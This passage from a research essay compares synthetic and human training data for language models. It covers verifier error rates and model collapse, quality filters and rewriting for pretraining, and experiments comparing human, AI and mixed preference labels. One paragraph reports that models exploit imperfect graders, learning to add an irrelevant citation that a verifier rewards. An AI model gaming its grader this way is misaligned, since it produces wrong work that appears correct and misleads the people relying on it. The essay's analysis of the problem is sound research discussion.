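| 90% | 90% | 60% |

In the last row, the verifier accepts right and wrong memos at the same rate, so it discards a tenth of the memos without increasing the share that are right.

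Question difficulty matters as much as the verifier. If the generator is right 5% of the time, only 19% of the memos the original verifier accepts are right. To get back to 87%, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 0.7% of the wrong memos. Overall accuracy can hide the effect of difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the 60% generator is right on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The accepted set is still 87% right overall, but hard questions make up only a third of it, and 34% of their accepted answers are wrong.

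Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how good selection has to be. For a problem with two possible answers and unlimited data, they prove that a student becomes perfectly accurate as long as the generator's error rate stays below

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the share of right answers accepted and $\psi$ the share of wrong ones. The memo verifier's rates give 0.82. Below this threshold, most of the accepted labels are right, and with enough examples the majority wins. Above it, the student learns the opposite of the truth. Real tasks are messier, and the switch is less sudden when data are limited.

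Feng and colleagues then trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. Its first answer was right 20.2% of the time. At least one of its 50 best candidates was right 60.4% of the time, but choosing among them by the model's own confidence was no more accurate than taking the first answer. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the model that generated them. Accuracy almost doubled when a verifier selected the answers perfectly, but that verifier compared each answer with the correct eigenvalues, so it already had all the information in a good label.

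Their experiment on news summaries gave less clear-cut results. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select among Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as selecting at random. Having Llama-2 select among its own summaries worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that it favoured articles that were easy to learn from, out of a larger pool than it had trained on. A model that writes well is therefore not necessarily good at verifying another model's work.

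### Selecting again and again

Developers often repeat the cycle of generating, checking and retraining. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this cycle for linear regression, with a verifier whose estimate of the truth may be biased. Early rounds help because checking removes random errors. Over many rounds, though, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, so if that estimate is biased, the model stops improving or gets worse.

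A similar pattern appeared with a generator of handwritten digits that had learned from only 500 images. A verifier trained on 60,000 real images guided it through 40 rounds, keeping the best tenth of its output for each digit so that the easy digits wouldn't crowd out the others. The generator ended with an error score of 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of one trained directly on all 60,000 images. Through the verifier, it had acquired much of what the verifier had learned from human data. Weaker verifiers led to an early plateau or a decline. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that skewed selection can itself cause collapse.

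In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict becomes a reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of learning depends on the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is 0.7 for the memo verifier. In their equations, any positive difference eventually leads to right answers, though a smaller one takes longer. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. They found the same turning point when they added random noise to the test results of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak score of 0.892 when the verifier rejected 5% of right answers and accepted 5% of wrong ones. The score was still 0.864 when those rates were 30% and 50%. Most settings had a single run, so small differences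 in score are unreliable.

These results depend on the errors being random. Suppose one in five wrong memos cites an impressive but irrelevant case, and the memo verifier accepts all of these but no other wrong memos. At first, it accepts 90% of right memos and 20% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.7. But a wrong memo with the irrelevant citation is rewarded every time, while a right memo is rewarded only 90% of the time, so training favours the irrelevant citation. Models exploit real graders in this way.

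### Whether a student can exceed its teacher

A common argument is that synthetic data can't make a model better than the one that generated the data. This argument is based on the data processing inequality from information theory. Processing a signal can't add information about its source, so a student model trained only on its teacher's output can't contain more information about the world than the teacher did.

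The theorem is correct, but it applies only if no outside information, such as a verifier's verdicts, enters the process. It also doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In the classical sense, the rules of a game already contain all the information about good play, but extracting it takes a great deal of computation. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase the epiplexity of data, though a high value doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any given task.

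Whether the argument holds in practice depends on how developers generate the data.

In distillation, the student usually ends up near or below its teacher, and copies the teacher's systematic mistakes and sometimes other traits. But it can be more accurate than the teacher's individual answers. If a teacher is right 60% of the time and its errors are scattered, a student that learns the most common answer to each kind of question will be right more often. Asking the teacher many times and taking the most common answer would do much the same. One student can also learn from several specialists. Lambert describes developers who train separate models in areas such as mathematics and code, then distil them into one. If every new student learns from the same fixed teacher, errors don't build up from one generation to the next, so collapse is less of a concern.

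Self-training with a verifier can improve a model by making its rare successes common. But a verifier can select only from what the model produces, and in Rad and colleagues' equations an answer that starts with zero probability always has zero probability. A developer can feasibly search for a success that occurs once in a thousand attempts, but probably not one that occurs once in a billion. Practice on easier problems may help the model solve harder ones, but equations that treat each prompt separately leave out this effect. The outside information can also be a hint. Lambert reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review its own attempts against a list of common bugs and learn from the feedback.

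When a model rewrites human text, the facts come from the original text. A model trained on the rewrites can therefore learn facts that the rewriter had not learned, and a weak rewriter may help train a stronger model. Experiments must measure how much this helps in pretraining.

Search with an exact check can go furthest, because the check doesn't depend on anyone having found the answer before. The clearest examples are from mathematics in 2026. By July, a search with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation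 problems. There is a formal version in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, called the construction completely new.

No model could have copied these results from human text, and developers can now train other models on them. But the models first learned their mathematics from people, and people posed the problems. Someone who understands the conjecture must also confirm that the formal statement matches it, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written.

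### Where expert judgement enters

No tool can check a tax memo the way Lean checks a proof. The theory also leaves out much of what makes memos hard to check. Feng and colleagues' theorem treats an answer as either right or wrong, but a memo can be correct and still useless to the client. Yi and colleagues measure a model by its distance from a single true set of parameters, and acknowledge that no such set may exist for language. None of the formulas measures variety or whether the questions are worth asking, so a million correct memos about the same easy sale would score as highly as a more useful dataset.

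Experts can supply some of what is missing by writing the rubric and adding cases that a generator rarely produces. They can also measure how good an automatic verifier is without reading most of the data. Suppose tax lawyers check 400 generated memos and find 160 wrong, 32 of which the verifier had accepted. Its false acceptance rate is then 20%, give or take about 6 percentage points, so between 84% and 91% of the accepted memos are probably right. At two hours per memo and Mercor's average of $95 an hour, the check costs $76,000, whether the full set holds ten thousand memos or ten million. The lawyers have to repeat the check with fresh memos when the generator changes, because a new model makes different mistakes and the verifier may be worse at catching them.

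## Pretraining experiments on selecting and generating text

Since experts can't write or read a whole pretraining corpus, developers use filters to pick web pages and models to rewrite them. In controlled experiments, both methods have let small models reach the same test scores with several times less computation. The people who designed and tested these methods read hardly any of the text.

### Newer text or newer models

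An experiment published in September 2026 separated progress in data from progress in model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other settings) and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) to UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered crawl of the web). The researchers trained small models using combinations of recipe and collection, then gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

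With a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, meaning that a model needed only a twelfth of the computation to reach the same score. Six years of improvements in recipes gave a multiplier of 3.7.

Together, the newest text and the newest recipe improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying these two figures (12.0 and 3.7) would give. The researchers call the gains mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the gains overlap a good deal when measured by computation saved.

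The models were also very small. At 20 tokens per parameter, $10^{19}$ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on just under 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 collection is big enough for that, so the 12-fold gain probably comes from better text rather than more text. For the same reason, the experiment couldn't show the main drawback of strict filtering, which is that it may leave too little text to train a large model.

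Models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 hand-picked sources including medical papers, legal opinions and patents, did surprisingly badly, scoring below models trained on OpenWebText. The researchers suspect that such material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Much of the Pile is expert writing, so the result may reflect the choice of tests more than the value of expert text.

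Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give most of the credit to algorithms. They start from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed modern components from a small model one at a time, most made less than a twofold difference. Replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 7.9-fold gain at an easy loss target and a 29-fold gain at a harder one. They extrapolate this gain to 352-fold at the scale of 2023 models. Following the Chinchilla rule adds another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they can explain.

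The extrapolation is a weak point. Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that an earlier version of the work extrapolated its measurements across about five orders of magnitude of computation. The forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues left out, such as finer-grained mixtures of experts. The September experiment also left them out, so its figure for recipes may be too low.

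The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different changes. The September experiment starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it excludes the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. It also used the best model size for every budget, so even the oldest recipe benefited from the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much less computation newer algorithms need to predict text equally well, while the September experiment tested whether newer text or newer recipes raise test scores more.

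Results also depend on how each study measures progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, partly because loss depends on the text used to measure it. When loss is measured on fixed text, better training data may not lower it and can even raise it. For example, models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, do better on knowledge tests than models trained on the wider crawl it came from, but they are worse at predicting ordinary web pages and social media posts.

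Test scores can instead overstate the value of text that resembles the tests. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, proposed the crossed design in August 2025 and bet that data would matter most. He argues that newer datasets are better largely because they match the skills developers measure. Ho thinks both data and scale-dependent algorithms matter, but that data better explains why models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation.

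### How to build a quality filter

Much of the progress in public datasets has come from filters. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they made the filter behind FineWeb-Edu. They first removed duplicates and obvious junk from the English text in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, which left 15 trillion tokens to filter.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first labelled 460,000 pages with a score from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt specified knowledge at primary and middle school level, because the model might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as the abstracts of scientific papers.

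Running such a large model on the whole collection would have cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate its scores. An existing model turns each page into a list of numbers, and the classifier computes a weighted sum of them. They trained the classifier on 410,000 of the labelled pages and tested it on the rest. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens then took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, or about $15,000 to $18,000 at the rental prices that Tramel uses. People reading the same text at 250 words a minute would need 750 million hours.

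Penedo and colleagues then kept only pages that scored at least 3, because this threshold gave the best balance between performance on tests of knowledge and on other tests. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), this left 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion.

Finally, they tested the filter by training models that differed only in their data. A model with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of unfiltered FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, where guessing gets 25%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

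*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of check into a competition. Entrants select text from a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens, and a model is trained on each selection with a fixed recipe. For their own entry, Li and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier to distinguish a collection assumed to be good from a random sample of web pages. This took about 400,000 documents in all and no page-by-page labels. They then kept the tenth of the pool that most resembled the collection assumed to be good.

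The collection used as the example of good text made a big difference. With Wikipedia, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.7 on 22 tests, scaled so that guessing gives 0. A mix of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, similar to what OpenAI used for GPT-3, gave 37.5. The best choice, a set of instructions with answers plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, gave 41.0. Few people would have guessed this result without a trial run.

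Hand-picked sources also stopped helping once the web text was well filtered. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange answers. This raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the base was a lightly filtered crawl, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the base was their own filtered crawl. These tests measure general language and knowledge, though, and Li and colleagues did add collections of code and mathematics for their final model.

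### Whether people can pick the useful pages

If people can recognise good training text, a filter that agrees with them should select text that produces better models. Li and colleagues tested this with 16 graduate students and professors in AI, who marked 499 random pages as good or bad for training. Three people judged each page, and all three agreed on 281 of them.

Agreement with these judgements did not predict which filters worked. One filter uses a language model to judge whether a page would be helpful. Given one page that people had marked good and one they had marked bad, it scored the good page higher about 82% of the time, but the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5. Several of the word-based classifiers led to scores above 31, and the best and worst of these both agreed with people about 73% of the time.

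Li and colleagues suspect that people choose too narrow a range of pages. That would make sense, because people judge pages one at a time and may approve a tenth good explanation of photosynthesis even though it adds little to the set a model learns from.

This result is weaker evidence about experts than it might seem. The volunteers knew about AI rather than the subjects of the pages, and they judged general usefulness. Their instructions gave a bland article on the pros and cons of buying a travel guide as an example of a good page. The experiment did not test much clearer tasks that draw on expertise, such as a tax lawyer looking for outdated advice.

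### What later filters changed

Some later teams chose the examples for training a quality classifier by their measured effect on a model, rather than assuming that text from a respected source would be good. The recipe in *MiniCPM4* (2025) first tests whether a candidate collection improves a model, and uses it to train the classifier only if it does.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) helps explain why opinions are a poor guide. Classifier filters raise test scores mostly by removing pages that resemble the bulk of the web, not by making the training text more like the good collection. The paper concludes that such filters fit training data to the tests, and that the filters' scores don't measure quality in any deeper sense.

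Stricter filtering eventually stops helping. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports tests of a German version of the FineWeb-Edu filter on models with 2.7 billion parameters. Raising the filter's threshold to 2 improved the models' scores, but raising it beyond 3 did not. A model trained on the rejected pages still learned something.

Filters can also favor pages with leaked test questions. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages and the classifier ranks pages with test questions highly, those questions become about 20 times as common in the training text. *Gaperon* (2025) argues that this happens with the DataComp-LM classifier. Li and colleagues had checked for this by removing the overlaps they could find between their training data and two tests, then training again. Scores rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU, so leaked questions probably don't explain their main result.

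### Rewriting pages and writing from scratch

Filtering can only reduce the supply of text, so developers have also tried generating more. Microsoft's phi models were an early attempt to generate knowledge from scratch, as textbooks and exercises. According to Tramel, the first phi model, from 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens of textbook-style data. It solved 50.6% of the problems in a standard programming test, rivalling models ten times its size. Phi-4's training data later included about 400 billion synthetic tokens, or 40% of the total.

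The difficulty is deciding what to write about, since a person or model has to list everything a language model should know. That list has no natural end. Cosmopedia, a public attempt to copy the approach, reached 25 billion tokens. Microsoft itself went back to mixing in web text.

Rewriting avoids this problem because the web page supplies the topic and the facts. A model might turn a rambling page about company sales into a list of questions and answers, or a clear summary. Nemotron-CC, a dataset from NVIDIA, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rewrites. BeyondWeb, from the data company DatologyAI, includes a wider variety of rewrites. Tramel reports that a model trained on 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an older web collection, with 14% as much computation, including that used to generate the text. However,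 RedPajama is a weak baseline by current standards, and DatologyAI sells data curation.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They generated more than a trillion tokens and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. For the prompts they tested, the training text was half synthetic and half original web text. The table gives average scores on 12 tests.

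| Training data | How it was made | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' filtered crawl | Selected | 13.77 |
| FineWeb pages with high educational scores | Selected | 11.82 |
| Cosmopedia | Generated textbooks and similar text | 10.33 |
| Rewrites in the style of Wikipedia | Rewritten | 13.14 |
| Varied questions and answers | Rewritten | 14.58 |
| Tables with a question | Rewritten | 14.83 |
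| Mathematical word problems with solutions | Rewritten | 15.31 |

Most of the older rewriting prompts did no better than the best filtered crawl. Those that did well changed a page's structure as well as its wording. Part of their advantage may come from the choice of tests, since two of the six categories are mathematics and understanding tables.

The size of the rewriting model hardly mattered beyond a certain point. For mathematical rewrites, a generator with 1 billion parameters led to a score of 15.31, and one with 27 billion led to a score of 14.76. The pattern held when Niklaus and colleagues trained larger student models with up to 6.2 billion parameters. This may be because reformatting a page takes much less ability than knowing its subject. But these tests don't show that small generators are as accurate as large ones, because the scores would barely change if a small model garbled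 a tax rule while rewriting it.

### How much generated text to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models to find out how much synthetic text is useful. They compared ordinary web pages with three kinds of synthetic text: polished rewrites, rewrites as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The researchers measured loss on human-written text the models had not seen.

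Models trained only on rewrites did no better than those trained on web pages, and models trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. But models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. The proportion mattered more for textbooks. A mix with one third textbooks beat plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two thirds textbooks did worse than web text alone.

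Kang and colleagues then searched for the best share and settled on about 30% for polished rewrites. For question-and-answer rewrites, the best share was closer to 50% for small models and fell towards 30% for larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs. The 30% figure is approximate because the search tried 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

The size of the speed-up also depends on the baseline. Kang and colleagues used web text without a quality filter, so their rewrites partly did what a filter could have done with less compute. Niklaus and colleagues compared rewrites with a well-filtered crawl and found smaller gains. A developer who already filters well would probably get a speed-up well below 5 to 10 times from rewriting.

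The results on model collapse were mixed. Training on rewritten text caused no deterioration in a single round, while training on generated textbooks caused some of the damage that the theory predicts. Kang and colleagues did not test repeated rounds.

Developers have adopted rewriting on a large scale anyway. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large model, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text. The full mix held 20 trillion tokens, so the synthetic share could be as high as about 40%. Niklaus and colleagues released FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token dataset made with the formats that performed best in their comparison.

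Many developers also reuse the same data. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens came from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection. The strengths and blind spots of a single prompt or filter can therefore affect many models.

Translation is another option where there is little text to rewrite. The main natural collections in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) total about 213 billion tokens for Indian languages, so its training mixtures also include model-translated text.

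### From small runs to frontier models

Nearly all these experiments used models far below the frontier. The September experiment went up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and the largest run by Li and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, used about $10^{23}$. For comparison, most of Anthropic's 2026 models stay below $10^{26}$ FLOP.

Some evidence suggests that results from smaller models carry over to larger ones. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data at several model sizes, and scores from models with 1.4 billion parameters correlated at 0.96 with scores from models with 7 billion. However, the larger models had only five times as many parameters.

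There are also reasons to expect smaller gains at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, but large ones may be trained on it without much harm. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text, and that the benefit of adding textbooks seemed to shrink as models grew. Better training recipes may also matter more at scale, since many are designed to keep very large training runs stable, which tiny models don't need.

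The amount of text also becomes a constraint. A run of 20 trillion tokens would have to go through FineWeb-Edu 15 times, far beyond the point where repetition is useful, or about four times with the looser threshold. The best filter for a small model can therefore be too strict for a large one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one example of how developers handle this. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique tokens, going through its code 2.3 times on average and its scientific and technical text 2.1 times, but using only part of its non-English web text.

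Adding rewritten versions of a small text collection can improve a model more than repeating the original text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested this with a 400-million-parameter model and 6.6 billion tokens of text. Training on the same text repeatedly gave an average test score of 46.8%. Adding generated variants raised the score to 50.3% and gave the collection an estimated effective size of 34.1 billion tokens, 5.2 times the original. Most of the gain remained when the generator was derived from the trained model itself, so the gain can't all have come from an outside model's knowledge.

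### Where people did the work

Human judgement went almost entirely into design and testing. People wrote the prompt that told Llama 3 what to look for, picked the Reddit forum, set the thresholds and decided which trial runs to trust, but they labelled very little text. For a Romanian filter, *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes annotating 50 Romanian texts by hand and using them, along with 50 translated texts that already had scores, to choose the model that would label the rest.

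Penedo and colleagues spent their money on trials, training more than 70 models over an estimated 80,000 H100 hours. That much computing would cost $200,000 to $240,000 at Tramel's rental prices. The same sum would pay experts at Mercor's average rate for about 2,300 hours, enough to read roughly 46 million of the 15 trillion tokens. The trials were clearly a better use of the money for choosing web pages in bulk.

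Specialist knowledge may still have a place in pretraining. None of these experiments paid experts to write new text, and general tests would not readily show its value. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, built to find school-level knowledge, keeps a smaller share of pages about business, finance and law. It could easily discard a careful guide to the tax on selling a subsidiary, and MMLU scores might still go up. A tax lawyer could help by spending days or weeks defining what a legal filter should look for, or writing questions that show when a model has lost this knowledge.

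Experts could also write a small amount of text for models to expand. If the 5.2-fold gain held at a much larger scale, a year's writing by Mercor's 30,000 experts would be equivalent to 156 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of a 20-trillion-token corpus, but a lot of text for a single field such as tax law.

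## Post-training experiments comparing human and synthetic data

Post-training sets are small enough for people to write or label every item, so developers can choose between human and synthetic data. In the best-known experiment that used equal numbers of human and synthetic labels, the models were about equally good. With equal budgets, synthetic data did much better at first but soon stopped improving the models, and human data needed far more money to compete. But most of the human data in these experiments came from crowd workers or internet users, so the results are weaker evidence about data from experts.

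### The same number of labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) took public data in which people had compared two summaries of a Reddit post or two replies from an assistant, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. Models can favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. On summaries, the large model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest version did so for 56%.

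"RLAIF vs. RLHF" compares a reward model trained on human preference labels with one trained on AI labels. A reward model learns from such labels to score answers, and each one supplied the rewards for training a small PaLM 2 model with RL. People then compared each trained model with the model before RL. For summaries, they preferred the model trained with AI labels 71% of the time and the one trained with human labels 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two trained models directly.

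The AI labels differed from the human ones. In helpful conversation, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted 67.8% of people's choices on new pairs, while the one trained on human labels predicted 76.0%. The difference in labels had no measurable effect on the final assistant, so agreement with human labels is a poor guide to how useful labels are for training.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. With AI labels, they got about the same quality for about an eleventh of the price, but they didn't test what the savings could buy.

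### The same number of dollars

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, instead gave each source the same budget. They trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to hold helpful conversations and to summarise Reddit posts. They first taught each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

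The human data came from existing collections. For the synthetic conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both the user's messages, in the role of a randomly chosen persona, and the assistant's replies. After one to three exchanges, it produced two versions of the final reply. A 32-billion-parameter model compared the two versions 32 times in random order, and the majority vote decided which was better. For summarisation, the smaller model wrote a Reddit-style post and two summaries of it. Filters removed about half of the raw output, partly because the generator often repeated the same phrases across personas.

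Banerjee and colleagues priced a human item at $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. A synthetic conversation cost $0.0102 and a synthetic summary pair $0.0194. Judging accounted for about 99% of the synthetic cost. Using one vote per pair instead of 32 would have cut the cost of the full set of 105,000 conversations from $1,068 to about $50, but made the labels noisier.

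| Budget | Human items | Synthetic conversations | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

An LLM judge compared each model's answers on 2,048 test prompts with reference answers that people had preferred. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

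Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending for helpfulness and the first $100 for summarisation. More data helped little and sometimes made results worse. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that a single small generator and a single judge had little new information left to add.

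The human data came from HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistant replies under explicit guidelines. Unlike the synthetic data, it barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama won 59% of comparisons after training on $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% for its best result with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, but its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human examples. It recovered to 42% after 6,000 examples and reached only 53% after 12,000, which cost $15,600.

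### Why the unit of comparison matters

Suppose one human item improves a model as much as $v$ synthetic ones. If both sources supply the same number of items, human data wins whenever $v$ is above 1. If both get the same budget, it wins only if

$$v>\frac{c_h}{c_s}$$

where $c_h$ and $c_s$ are the prices of a human and a synthetic item. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, a human item would have to be worth about 127 synthetic ones for helpfulness and 67 for summarisation. At Lee and colleagues' prices, the threshold was only 11.

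This rule works only while both sources are still improving the model. Once adding synthetic data stops improving the model, human data that still improves it can overtake synthetic data, whatever the human data costs. A small laboratory with $500 and a frontier developer with $5 million could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same curves.

The experiment by Banerjee and colleagues also allows a rough comparison by number of items, since $13,000 buys 10,000 human conversations and $100 buys 9,800 synthetic ones. For Llama and Qwen, the human conversations beat even the best synthetic result, so they were worth more per item, though not 127 times more, which is the ratio of their prices. On summarisation, most of the synthetic gain came from the first 5,200 pairs, but 10,000 human pairs still did worse than the synthetic peak, so price alone probably doesn't explain that result.

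The answers may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed only who labelled them, while Banerjee and colleagues compared whole datasets, so the prompts and answers differed too. Their human summarisation data dates from 2020, when people chose between summaries written by much older models, and the trained models learned to imitate the chosen summaries. People choosing between a current model's summaries might produce much better data for a similar price.

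The low price of model-generated labels also matters in simpler labelling work. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares hate-speech classifiers trained on 25,000 labels from a model, which cost $29, with classifiers trained on 530 human labels, which cost $44. Although software chose which posts people labelled, the model's labels still led to clearly better results for three of the four classifiers and similar results for the fourth.

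### Biases in both directions

Several features of the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues could have changed the outcome, and they don't all favour the same side.

The low-budget results probably understate the value of human data. Every model trained on its data twice, in batches of 16. The 76 human examples that $100 buys therefore provided only about 10 updates in each training stage, compared with about 1,200 for the synthetic conversations that the same amount buys. The small human sets may have had little effect partly because of this, and more passes through the data might have helped.

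The price of $1.30 favours human data. HelpSteer3 items average 1,052 tokens, nearly six times as long as those in Anthropic's collection, so new items would probably cost more than that. The general pattern held for prices between $1.00 and $1.60, but these are still crowd-work prices. Experts cost far more, although their labels may also be far better, so a comparison using experts could be more or less favourable to human data.

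The generator's small size probably limits how much the synthetic data helps. A stronger model could write more varied and accurate conversations, which might raise the level at which performance plateaus.

The final LLM judge probably favours synthetic data, because the synthetic labels also came from an LLM judge with overlapping instructions. In summarisation, the final judge was also instructed to reject summaries longer than the post and to prioritise brevity over coverage. Models trained on synthetic data averaged 92 tokens per summary, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on a mixture averaged only 37 tokens and still did worse than those trained on synthetic data.

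To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so their labels are a weak test of the judge's accuracy on that task. Lee and colleagues had people evaluate the final models, so their smaller claim is better supported.

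### Mixing sources, and human data that did harm

Banerjee and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of human and synthetic data by splitting a $13,000 budget between them, with 95% to 99% going to human data. Synthetic items cost so little that they still outnumbered the human ones. For helpfulness, even the 99% split bought about 12,700 synthetic conversations and 9,900 human ones.

The mixtures almost always did worse than the better of the two pure sources, and sometimes worse than both. For Llama on summarisation, they scored between 52% and 56%, below the 59% for human data alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from combining AI and human labels for summaries. But both experiments pooled the data without testing whether human labels help more on pairs that the model is likely to get wrong.

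Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset made all three models score lower on helpfulness than their untrained baselines. The dataset infers human preferences from Reddit, counting a comment as better if it has a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post. Banerjee and colleagues tried keeping only four serious question-and-answer forums, requiring a large gap in scores and taking one pair per post, but this didn't solve the problem. Reddit users also vote for jokes and for comments that are easy to see, and a forum comment is a poor template for an assistant's reply. Annotators have biases too, but they are at least asked which answer is more helpful.

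### Sending only some items to people

If human labels are expensive, it makes sense to buy them where a model's labels are least reliable. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair of responses and trained a reward model on those labels. Most of the labels were right, so a pair was probably mislabeled if the reward model disagreed with its label.

The researchers kept the labels that the reward model's scores strongly supported, automatically reversed those the scores most strongly contradicted, and sent the next most doubtful pairs to people for labelling. They then retrained the reward model, counting each human label four times so that the far more numerous AI labels wouldn't dominate, and repeated the process. They used the final reward model to label the whole dataset for DPO.

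The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the resulting model to the one before preference training.

| Source of labels | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% of pairs chosen for doubt | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

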